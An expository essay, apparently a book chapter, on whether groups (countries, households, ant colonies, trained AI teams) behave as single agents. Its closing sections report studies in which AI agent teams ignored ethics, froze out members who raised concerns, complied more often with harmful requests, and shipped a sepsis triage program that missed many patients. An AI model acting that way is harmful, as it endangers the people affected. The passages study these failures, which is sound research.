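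Median voting does not guarantee that a country will behave like one agent. It would if the same citizen always cast the median vote, because the country would then behave exactly like that citizen. But a change in preferences, at home or abroad, can make someone else the median voter, and that person may react differently to the world's pollution.

Under the random dictator rule, the model's predictions were worse than the baseline's, even though each country does exactly what one of its citizens wants in any one round. The country's goal changes with the lottery, but the model predicts a single pollution level without using the winner's identity. A model that included the winner's identity could fit perfectly. The high error is therefore evidence that the country has no fixed goal, but not that it lacks a goal in each round.

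### Why almost any rule could pass

The low errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the network may pick a new α for every country after every intervention. We can rearrange the equation for q_c to get

α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q).

Whatever the countries do, this formula gives values of α that make the one-agent model reproduce it, for any δ we like.

Suppose two countries each have δ = 0.2 and set their pollution by an arbitrary rule, such as looking up the average tax in a table of random numbers. Their pollution levels are 3 and 1 before an intervention, and 2 and 5 afterwards. The model fits the first pair with α values of 7.6 and 3.6, and the second with 6.8 and 12.8. It describes both countries as agents pursuing their goals, although neither considers what its citizens want.

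A large enough network with enough data could therefore fit any deterministic voting rule. In practice the error measures how easily this network can learn the rule from 1,000 examples.

As a safeguard, the definition of a causal abstraction allows the mapping for a team-level variable to use only the member-level variables that it stands for. But the simulation puts the preferences of all 1,000 citizens into one variable, so the safeguard has no effect, and one country's α can depend on what citizens of another country want.

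A stricter test would let a country's α depend only on its own citizens. If preferences change only abroad, the country's α and δ must both stay the same, and its pollution must change linearly with the world total. Suppose the intervention in the example affected only the second country's citizens. The first country's α must stay at 7.6, so the model predicts that the first country pollutes 2.33 when the second pollutes 5. The first country actually polluted 2, so the model fails.

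VCG would pass this test, since its α is the sum of the citizens' a's divided by the sum of their b's. Median voting might fail slightly when events abroad change who casts the middle vote. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated δ using the kind of interventions this test needs, so the fit of those ten points to a line is better evidence about median voting than the final error is.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores the intervention. A stronger baseline would be a second network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, with no utility functions for countries. If that network did equally well, the countries' goals would have added nothing to the forecasts. The goals would be more useful if they also predicted something new, such as how the other four countries respond when a treaty fixes the pollution of the fifth. Jørgensen and colleagues present the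 simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows how to set up such a comparison.

### Households with one utility function or two

Economists have a similar problem with households. The standard theory of demand describes one person with one utility function, but most households contain several people. In the unitary model, a couple maximizes a single utility function subject to a single budget. In the collective model, each partner has their own utility function. The model assumes only that, however they settle disagreements, the outcome is efficient, meaning no other choice would make one better off without making the other worse off.

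An efficient couple acts as if it were maximizing

μU₁ + (1 − μ)U₂,

where the weight μ measures how much say the first member has. If μ never changes, this is just one utility function and the unitary model is correct. The two models make different predictions only if μ depends on prices, on income or on who receives the income.

The economist Robert Pollak explains that the unitary model implies income pooling, meaning that a couple's spending depends on their total income from sources other than work, not on how much each of them receives. Suppose the first member cares only about books and the second only about records, each receives 50, and U₁ and U₂ are the logarithms of the amounts spent on books and records. The couple then spends a share μ of their income on books. If μ is always 1/2, they spend 50 on books no matter who receives the money. If μ equals the first member's share of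 income, moving 20 from the second member to the first raises spending on books from 50 to 70.

The models also differ over prices. Economists measure how the price of good j affects purchases of good i after giving the household just enough money to afford what it bought before:

sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂x.

Here q stands for quantities bought, p for prices and x for total spending. The table of these numbers is the Slutsky matrix, S. If the household maximizes a single utility function, S must be symmetric, meaning sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ. For example, if a small rise in the price of tea makes the household buy two more units of coffee, the same rise in the price of coffee must make it buy two more units of tea.

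In a collective household, a price change can also shift the weight μ. By the chain rule, the matrix becomes

S = M + uvᵀ, with uᵢ = ∂qᵢ/∂μ and vⱼ = ∂μ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂μ/∂x.

M is the matrix we would see if μ were fixed, so it is symmetric. The second term has rank one, so its columns are all multiples of the same list of numbers, u. This is because each price can affect the balance between two people only by moving it toward one of them or the other. A household whose members wasted money in unpredictable ways would not generally fit this pattern. Testing for the pattern requires data on at least five goods, because any smaller matrix that satisfies the household's budget constraint can be written in this form.

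Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested these predictions with Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected both symmetry and income pooling for two-person households, but they did not reject symmetry for people living alone. They did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions for the couples.

The result is more convincing because people living alone passed the symmetry test. If they had failed it too, the problem might have been in the data or the demand equations. But the collective model allows every pattern that the unitary model allows and many others, so we should expect it to pass more often. Passing is also weak evidence for the collective model if the test would rarely detect an inefficient household.

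### Paying child benefit to mothers

Income pooling is hard to test because families partly choose their incomes. A mother who wants to spend more on her children may work more. Her income and the family's spending on children will then rise together even if the couple pools all its income. A good test needs something other than the family's own choices to change which partner receives the money.

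Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, studied a British reform of the late 1970s, after which a large payment for children went to wives. Families spent more on children's clothing after the reform. The unitary model predicts no such change if total income stays the same.

Other things changed in Britain during those years, so comparing spending before and after the reform could mislead. In *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, Ward-Batts studied the same reform using data on individual households and a wide range of goods. Spending shifted in ways that suggest mothers and children gained at fathers' expense. Married couples without children, who were not eligible for the benefit, showed no similar shift, which makes it less likely that a general change in prices or fashions was responsible.

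Another possible explanation is that parents spend more on their children when money is labelled "child benefit", whoever receives it. That could explain the spending on children's clothing, but not why mothers gained too.

Later studies have mostly supported the collective model. Attanasio and Lechene, who studied household spending in Mexico, and Del Boca and Flinn, who studied how American couples use their time, both published results in 2014 that favored efficiency. One exception is Burkina Faso, where Christopher Udry found that households farmed women's plots less intensively than men's, other things being equal. These households could have increased their total harvest by moving some labor and fertilizer to the women's plots, so they fit neither the unitary model nor the collective one.

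A household can also pass the income-pooling test without being one agent. Suppose two parents keep separate budgets and each spends some of their own money on their child. If a reform moves 10 units of income from the father to the mother, he may spend 10 less on the child while she spends 10 more. The child receives the same total as before, and each parent has the same amount left over, so neither has a reason to change their other spending. Their spending looks pooled even though they choose separately and may want different things.

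Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, mention a reason to prefer the collective model that doesn't depend on such data. Economists usually try to explain group behavior by the choices of individuals, and it is inconsistent to make an exception for households. That may be a good principle for building theories, but it isn't evidence about which model predicts better.

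We could also describe a collective household as one agent whose utility function changes when its members' incomes do. This agent would fit the British data if the mapping from incomes to utility functions were as flexible as the mapping in the voting simulation. Economists were able to reject the unitary model because it requires the household's goal to stay the same when money moves from one member to the other.

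### Kirman's objection to the representative individual

Economists often model all the consumers in a country as one "representative individual". Alan Kirman argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that when many people each maximize their own utility, their total demand need not look like the demand of any single person. Even if it does, the representative individual may respond to a new policy differently from the people it represents.

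If a thousand people each want at most one bicycle, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, then about 1,000 − p of them buy one at a price of p. A single person who valued the first bicycle at about 1,000, the second at about 999 and so on would buy the same number at every price. An economist with sales records at a hundred different prices would find that this imaginary person fits them all.

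Now suppose the price is 500 and the government gives a bicycle to each of 500 people chosen by lottery. The winners may not resell them. The representative individual already has 500 bicycles, values the next one at about 500, and so buys almost none. But about half of the 500 people who lost the lottery would pay more than 500, so the shops sell about 250 bicycles.

The one-agent model failed because the policy changed which people had bicycles, whereas the price changes had affected everyone alike. If the representative individual really existed, it would make no difference who received the gifts. The model can fail for the same reason when money is redistributed. If everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, moving money between people leaves total spending on each good unchanged, and the model still works. Otherwise it may fail, as it did for the couple with the books and records.

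Kirman also pointed out that the representative individual can prefer one situation to another when every person it represents has the opposite preference. Its utility function may therefore summarize what people buy well but poorly indicate what would benefit them. Similarly, the two firms' potential predicted their output even though it was nobody's goal.

### Ant colonies and decoy nests

In some ant species, the colony chooses more consistently than its members do. *Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies that move together when they need a new nest. A scout that finds a good site leads nestmates to it one at a time. Once enough ants have gathered there, they start carrying the others, which is much faster than leading them.

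A decoy is an option that nobody should want, added to influence which of the other options gets chosen. If an agent gives each nest a fixed utility, adding a bad nest can't change which of two better nests it prefers. Humans and other animals often fail this test by favoring whichever good option is similar to the decoy but clearly better.

In 2009 Edwards and Pratt tested whether decoys would change which nests 26 ant colonies chose, an experiment described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. The colonies first chose between two nests, A and B, and split roughly equally. The researchers then added decoys. One was similar to nest B but had an even brighter interior, which these ants dislike, so it could have made B look better by comparison. Neither this decoy nor the others affected the colonies' choices.

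Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same kind of choice to whole colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good nests depending on which decoy nest was offered with them, while the colonies again chose consistently. If a goal requires a stable ranking of the options, only the colonies met this requirement.

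The isolated ants all tended to make the same mistake, so colonies can't be avoiding it by cancelling out random errors, as groups often do. Sasaki and Pratt suggest that colonies avoid it by dividing the work of deciding among many ants, so that no ant has to process all the options.

*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model of how this could work. Each ant that visits a nest either accepts it and recruits others or rejects it and keeps searching, without comparing it with other nests. Suppose an ant accepts A and B on half of its visits to each, and the decoy on a tenth of its visits. Adding the decoy wastes some of the scouts' time, but A and B remain equally likely to gain recruits. The decoy can make B look better only to an ant that compares them, and an ant that has to choose a nest alone may well make that comparison.

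When the experimenters isolated an ant, they also changed its task, which complicates the comparison between team and members. In a colony, an ant may visit only one of the nests, so its preferences when alone may be a poor guide to the decision rule it follows there. A member-level model in which ants accept or reject nests one at a time can also predict the colony's consistency, although a model that treats the colony as a large copy of an isolated ant cannot. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the colony overrules irrational members.

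Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, note that having many options impairs the choices of lone ants more than those of colonies. They tested two models to explain the difference. If an ant or colony compares nests directly, it should take longer to choose between two than to accept one, but evaluating them separately and in parallel shouldn't cause this delay. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they differ, whereas colonies take less time. We would expect this if only lone ants compare nests.

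The same paper mentions a perceptual task in which colonies did better than single ants when the task was hard but worse when it was easy, so colonies are not better choosers in general. Pratt also co-authored both decoy experiments and the 2018 study, so it would be useful for an unconnected laboratory to repeat them.

A colony's preferences can also change with experience. In an experiment with 54 colonies, Sasaki and Pratt had ants choose between nests with small entrances and nests with dark interiors, two features that ants like. Experience changed how much weight the colonies gave to each feature (Live Science, *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*). A utility function estimated from a colony's early choices could therefore mispredict its later ones, even if decoys would not have affected any of those choices.

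### When feedback makes a group inconsistent

Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, doubt that it makes sense to classify groups as rational or irrational. In their model, members are more likely to commit to an option if others have already done so, and commitment fades at a constant rate. If this feedback is weak, the largest share of members always ends up at the best option. If it is strong, the group can also settle on a worse option that happened to gain an early lead.

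Strong feedback thus creates the same problem as Hi-Lo, where a pair can get stuck at (0,0). Nicolis and colleagues don't call this irrational in itself, because switching can hurt the group once many members have committed. But the strength at which the group starts to get stuck depends on the number of options, so a feedback strength that works well for four options can work badly for two. Adding a poor option can therefore change how often the group picks the best one, even if no member's opinion of any option has changed.

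The share of the group that commits to the best option also varies a great deal. In one case with three options, it was only 36%, with 32% committing to each of the others. In another case, it was 96%.

The model could explain why different species get different results. Slime molds, which are single cells that spread out in search of food, change their preferences between foods when an experimenter adds another option. They build connections to food through strong feedback. The ants recruit one nestmate at a time, which is much weaker feedback, and their preferences stay stable. If Nicolis and colleagues are right, strengthening the feedback in the ants' recruitment would make the colony's choices inconsistent without changing how any ant judges a nest.

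## What interventions show about trained AI teams

Engineers can intervene on a team of AI programs more precisely than biologists can on an ant colony. They can swap one member for another, switch one off, or change the reward and resume training. How the team responds depends partly on how it learned.

### Learning from one reward

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways to train a team whose members see different things but receive one reward. A centralized learner is a single program that receives everything the members observe and picks the joint action. Independent learners each adjust their own decision rule to the shared reward and treat their teammates as part of the environment. Centralized training with separate execution combines the two by training all the members together but giving each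 a rule it can follow alone.

In their version of the combined method, a program learns to divide the team's expected future reward among the members:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂).

Here hᵢ is what member i has observed and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. Training adjusts both parts so that their sum predicts the team's reward. Each member then picks the action that maximizes its own part, and a central controller maximizing the sum would choose the same joint action. The team-level and member-level descriptions therefore agree exactly, but only about the sum, which can be a poor estimate of the real reward.

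In Hi-Lo, for example, no sum of two separate parts can match all four payoffs. Suppose each member chooses 1 with probability ε during training. The best-fitting sum favors 1 only if 2ε > 1 − ε, that is, if ε > 1/3. A best-responding member faces the same threshold. A pair that rarely tries 1 will settle on (0,0), even though a single process trains both members.

On seven small maze tasks, this method did much better than centralized or independent learning. In one task, two programs fetched objects, and the team scored 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The value assigned to one member rose just before that member's own delivery, although the reward always went to the team. Training had shaped this value only to help predict the team's reward, but an observer might conclude from the rise that the member wants to make deliveries itself.

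Engineers can also use one network to control every member, a method called parameter sharing. Members that observe the same things then behave identically, unless the network also receives a label for each member's role. Any adjustment to the network changes all the members at once, so the team has a single adapting process, whereas a team of independent learners has one for each member.

A single adapting process can still settle on the worse of two coordinated outcomes. In Hi-Lo, a shared network without role labels chooses 1 with the same probability p for both players, and the expected reward is lowest at p = 1/3. Training that gradually increases this reward will end at (1,1) if p starts above 1/3, and at the worse outcome, (0,0), if p starts below it.

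### Replacing a partner

Many programs learn through self-play, in which one learner controls every player during training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to explain why such programs can fail with partners they didn't train with. Two players each pick a lever and get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Programs that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. Programs that trained separately have probably settled on different levers, and average only 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both picked the tenth lever, which is the only one with a different reward from the rest.

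Other-Play changes the training objective to reward this kind of choice. It looks for the pair of rules (π₁, π₂) that maximizes

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected reward and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a swap of two equally good levers. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels earns little under this objective.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they rely on a limited supply of hints. For each method, the researchers trained 12 programs that differed in network design or random starting point. Some also learned to predict whether a card was playable.

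| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with a program from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Programs that were about equally skilled with their own partners did terribly with each other. One program used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

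The programs' decision rules stayed fixed during these games. A member that pursued a high score and could adapt would have changed its rule when it got a new partner. These programs couldn't adapt, so their failure with new partners isn't evidence of what they would have done if they could learn. The scores show that much of the skill belonged to the pair, but not that the pair had a goal, since two lookup tables that happened to match would also fail with new partners.

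Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the programs. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with a self-play program. The people could adapt during a game, so this test differs from pairing two fixed programs.

Later methods reduced the loss further, but sometimes lowered scores with familiar partners. In the three-player results of *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play scored 23.98 with familiar partners and 17.36 with unfamiliar ones. Off-belief learning scored 20.52 and 20.41, about 3.5 points lower with familiar partners and 3 points higher with unfamiliar ones.

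Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that standard training methods still typically produce arbitrary conventions, which remain a problem when agents play with unfamiliar partners. To test whether Other-Play depends on details of the code, they created 22 versions of the training program and kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own partners in Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark. Agents that had not trained together averaged 4.89 when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions. Developers who agree to use Other-Play may therefore not need to agree on every programming choice, though the experiment covered only one game.

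People and programs trained in other ways are harder to coordinate with because they have agreed on nothing in advance. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) used more than 100,000 human games of Hanabi to build simulated human players, which others can use as partners to test their own programs.

Language models can also fail to coordinate, as *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) shows with an example from a small version of Hanabi. Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two of GPT 5.2's cards were 1s. One was a playable red 1, and the other was a useless duplicate that an earlier hint had already marked. Gemini therefore expected GPT 5.2 to play the newly marked card. GPT 5.2 instead played the duplicate, following a convention common among human players that every hinted card will eventually be useful. The member-level description explains this failure better than the team-level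 one, because each model acted sensibly given what it expected of the other.

### Idling a member

Sunehag and colleagues found that centralized learning could produce a "lazy agent", a member that does almost nothing while another does the work. In their example, two soccer programs share a reward for goals. If one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse whenever the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

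Given how well two teammates currently play, the weaker one's best response may be to do nothing, so an inactive player may still share the team's goal. The team's score is also poor evidence about that player, because the active one could have earned all of it.

An engineer can measure a member's contribution by replacing its action with a default one and seeing how much the team's reward falls. Some training methods reward each member for this difference instead of for the team's total. The contributions need not add up to that total. When a pair plays (1,1) in Hi-Lo, switching either player's action to 0 lowers the pair's reward from 2 to 0, so the two contributions sum to 4 although the pair earns 2.

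A lazy member contributes almost nothing, but we can't tell from that whether it would take over if needed. If an engineer disabled its better-scoring teammate without further training, the lazy member would probably remain idle. If training resumed and the lazy member then learned to score, we would know that training can still get it to pursue the reward.

Sharing one network among the members makes laziness less likely, because what the active member learns also changes the other. In the hardest version of the fetching task, teams trained with value decomposition had a lazy member when the networks were separate, but learned the task perfectly when the members shared a network and had role labels. Sharing worked less well in a task where one member earned the team ten times as much as the other for the same action.

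### Changing the reward

Suppose a shared network has learned to choose 1 almost every time in Hi-Lo, and someone changes the payoff of (1,1) to x. If p is the network's probability of choosing 1, the expected reward becomes xp² + (1 − p)². The table shows where the pair ends up if engineers freeze the network, continue training it, or restart training at p = 1/2.

| New payoff of (1,1) | Frozen | Training continues | Training restarts |
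|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| −1 | (1,1) | (0,0) | (0,0) |

As in the earlier example with frozen programs, a payoff of 0.5 changes the pair's behavior only if training starts over. An engineer who only continued training with that payoff might wrongly conclude that the pair no longer responds to the reward, but a payoff of −1 shows that it does.

A team-level agent would move to (0,0) in both rows. Continued training leads there only when one member switching alone would also help, so the single network behaves like two members, each best-responding to the other.

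### Ten language models guess a number

Teams of language models usually get their goals from written instructions instead of a reward, so researchers can intervene by changing the instructions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or each other's guesses. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

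Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 255. If they all guess 25, the total is too low, and if they all move to 26, it is too high. They can succeed only if some guess differently from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

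To see whether the groups were more than collections of separate agents, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but not separately. For example, two coin flips together tell us whether the coins match, but neither does alone. One of the measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. A second measure looks for synergy in pairs of agents, and a third measures how well groups of three predict the next error. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data to rule out patterns that arise by chance.

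Taken together, the groups showed significant synergy under all three sets of instructions, but the evidence for individual groups was weaker. Only about 3.5% passed the first test at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, although the pooled result was highly significant. On the pair measure, 37% of the plain groups passed, 44% of those with personas, and only 18% of those with personas that were also told to think about others. But this last set of groups was the only one that did better than the shuffled data on the third measure, and it also had the clearest differences between members.

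Riedl concludes that the third set of instructions turned the agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit, but GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often under all three sets. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information agents share) predicted success alone, though their combination did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets the redundancy as alignment on a goal. But agents that separately follow the same feedback would also share information. If someone fixed one agent's guess at 0, the feedback would push the others upward, whether or not any of them was thinking about the group.

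The experiment is therefore good evidence that instructions change how members coordinate, but weak evidence that the team has a goal. Riedl did not try to show that the groups outperform a single agent. Outperforming one would not establish collective intelligence anyway, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports mixed results on whether teams outperform single agents.

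Results varied across four other models. Llama 3.1 8B solved the task in at most 14% of groups, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash solved it in 60% to 75%. Qwen3 often repeated the same reasoning. For example, when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, it treated this as a contradiction and didn't account for changes in the other members' guesses. Riedl got better results by telling Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

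### When a team behaves worse than one member alone

In other experiments, researchers give the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, used 12 tasks in which a business aim conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks required a consulting proposal and two required a piece of software. The researchers scored the ethics of the proposals with a rubric based on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

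With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business aim but worse on ethics, where their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, which earned them high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

Members with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, often ignored ethical issues. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped including those agents. This in effect removed them from the team, so they no longer influenced the final proposal.

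Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting teams with different structures and mixtures of instructions. Some members had ordinary instructions, and others were encouraged to ignore ethics. Teams with more ordinary members scored higher on ethics and lower on business. The team's conduct therefore depended on what its members were told, as a member-level description predicts. But with ordinary instructions, teams behaved differently from members working alone, so how a member behaves alone isn't enough to predict how the team will behave.

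The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared for the consulting tasks and one software task, but stayed the same for the other software task. Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5-mini showed a consistent gap.

A team can behave better than a single agent. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful requests, first alone and then as a pair in which one agent could delegate the work to the other. The rate of full compliance fell from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 24% to 20% for Kimi K2.5, but rose from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

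These rates aren't fully comparable. The rate for pairs is how often the second agent carried out the instruction it received, even if the first agent had made that instruction harmless. GPT-5's rate rose from 22% for one agent to 37% for a pair, though the first agent passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of cases. DeepSeek's first agent passed it on in 65% of cases, so its pairs must have fully carried out a harmful instruction in at least 43% of cases, which is still more than the 31% for one agent. The delegating agent was also under pressure to complete the task, and the agent working alone was not, so delegation may not explain the whole increase.

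### Who checks the finished program?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what would bring a team's behavior back to that of a single agent. Several of them also worked on the study by Shen and colleagues. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

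In one version, a single coder did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single coder's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender without too much misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

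The program may have missed the sepsis cases because the team had a goal of its own, to save money, or because each coder worked on its own part and nobody checked the finished program. The lower costs don't show which explanation is right, because any program that misses patients spends less.

The interventions support the second explanation. Across the five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than the ordinary team did. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the team's rate by about 26 points, and adding a written statement of the safety requirements brought the total improvement to about 32 points. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible nor having the coders review each other's work reliably closed the gap. This resembles a coordination problem, in which each member can leave the checking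 to someone else.

The transcripts fit this explanation too. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice harm and try to fix it, and these differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. But the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels. In the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap less well.

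The safety lead's success doesn't rule out a team goal of saving money, because the lead could edit any file and the other coders had little chance to resist. A better test would make treatment as cheap as discharge. A team that wanted to save money would then have no reason to miss patients, but a team that failed to check its program would probably still miss some.
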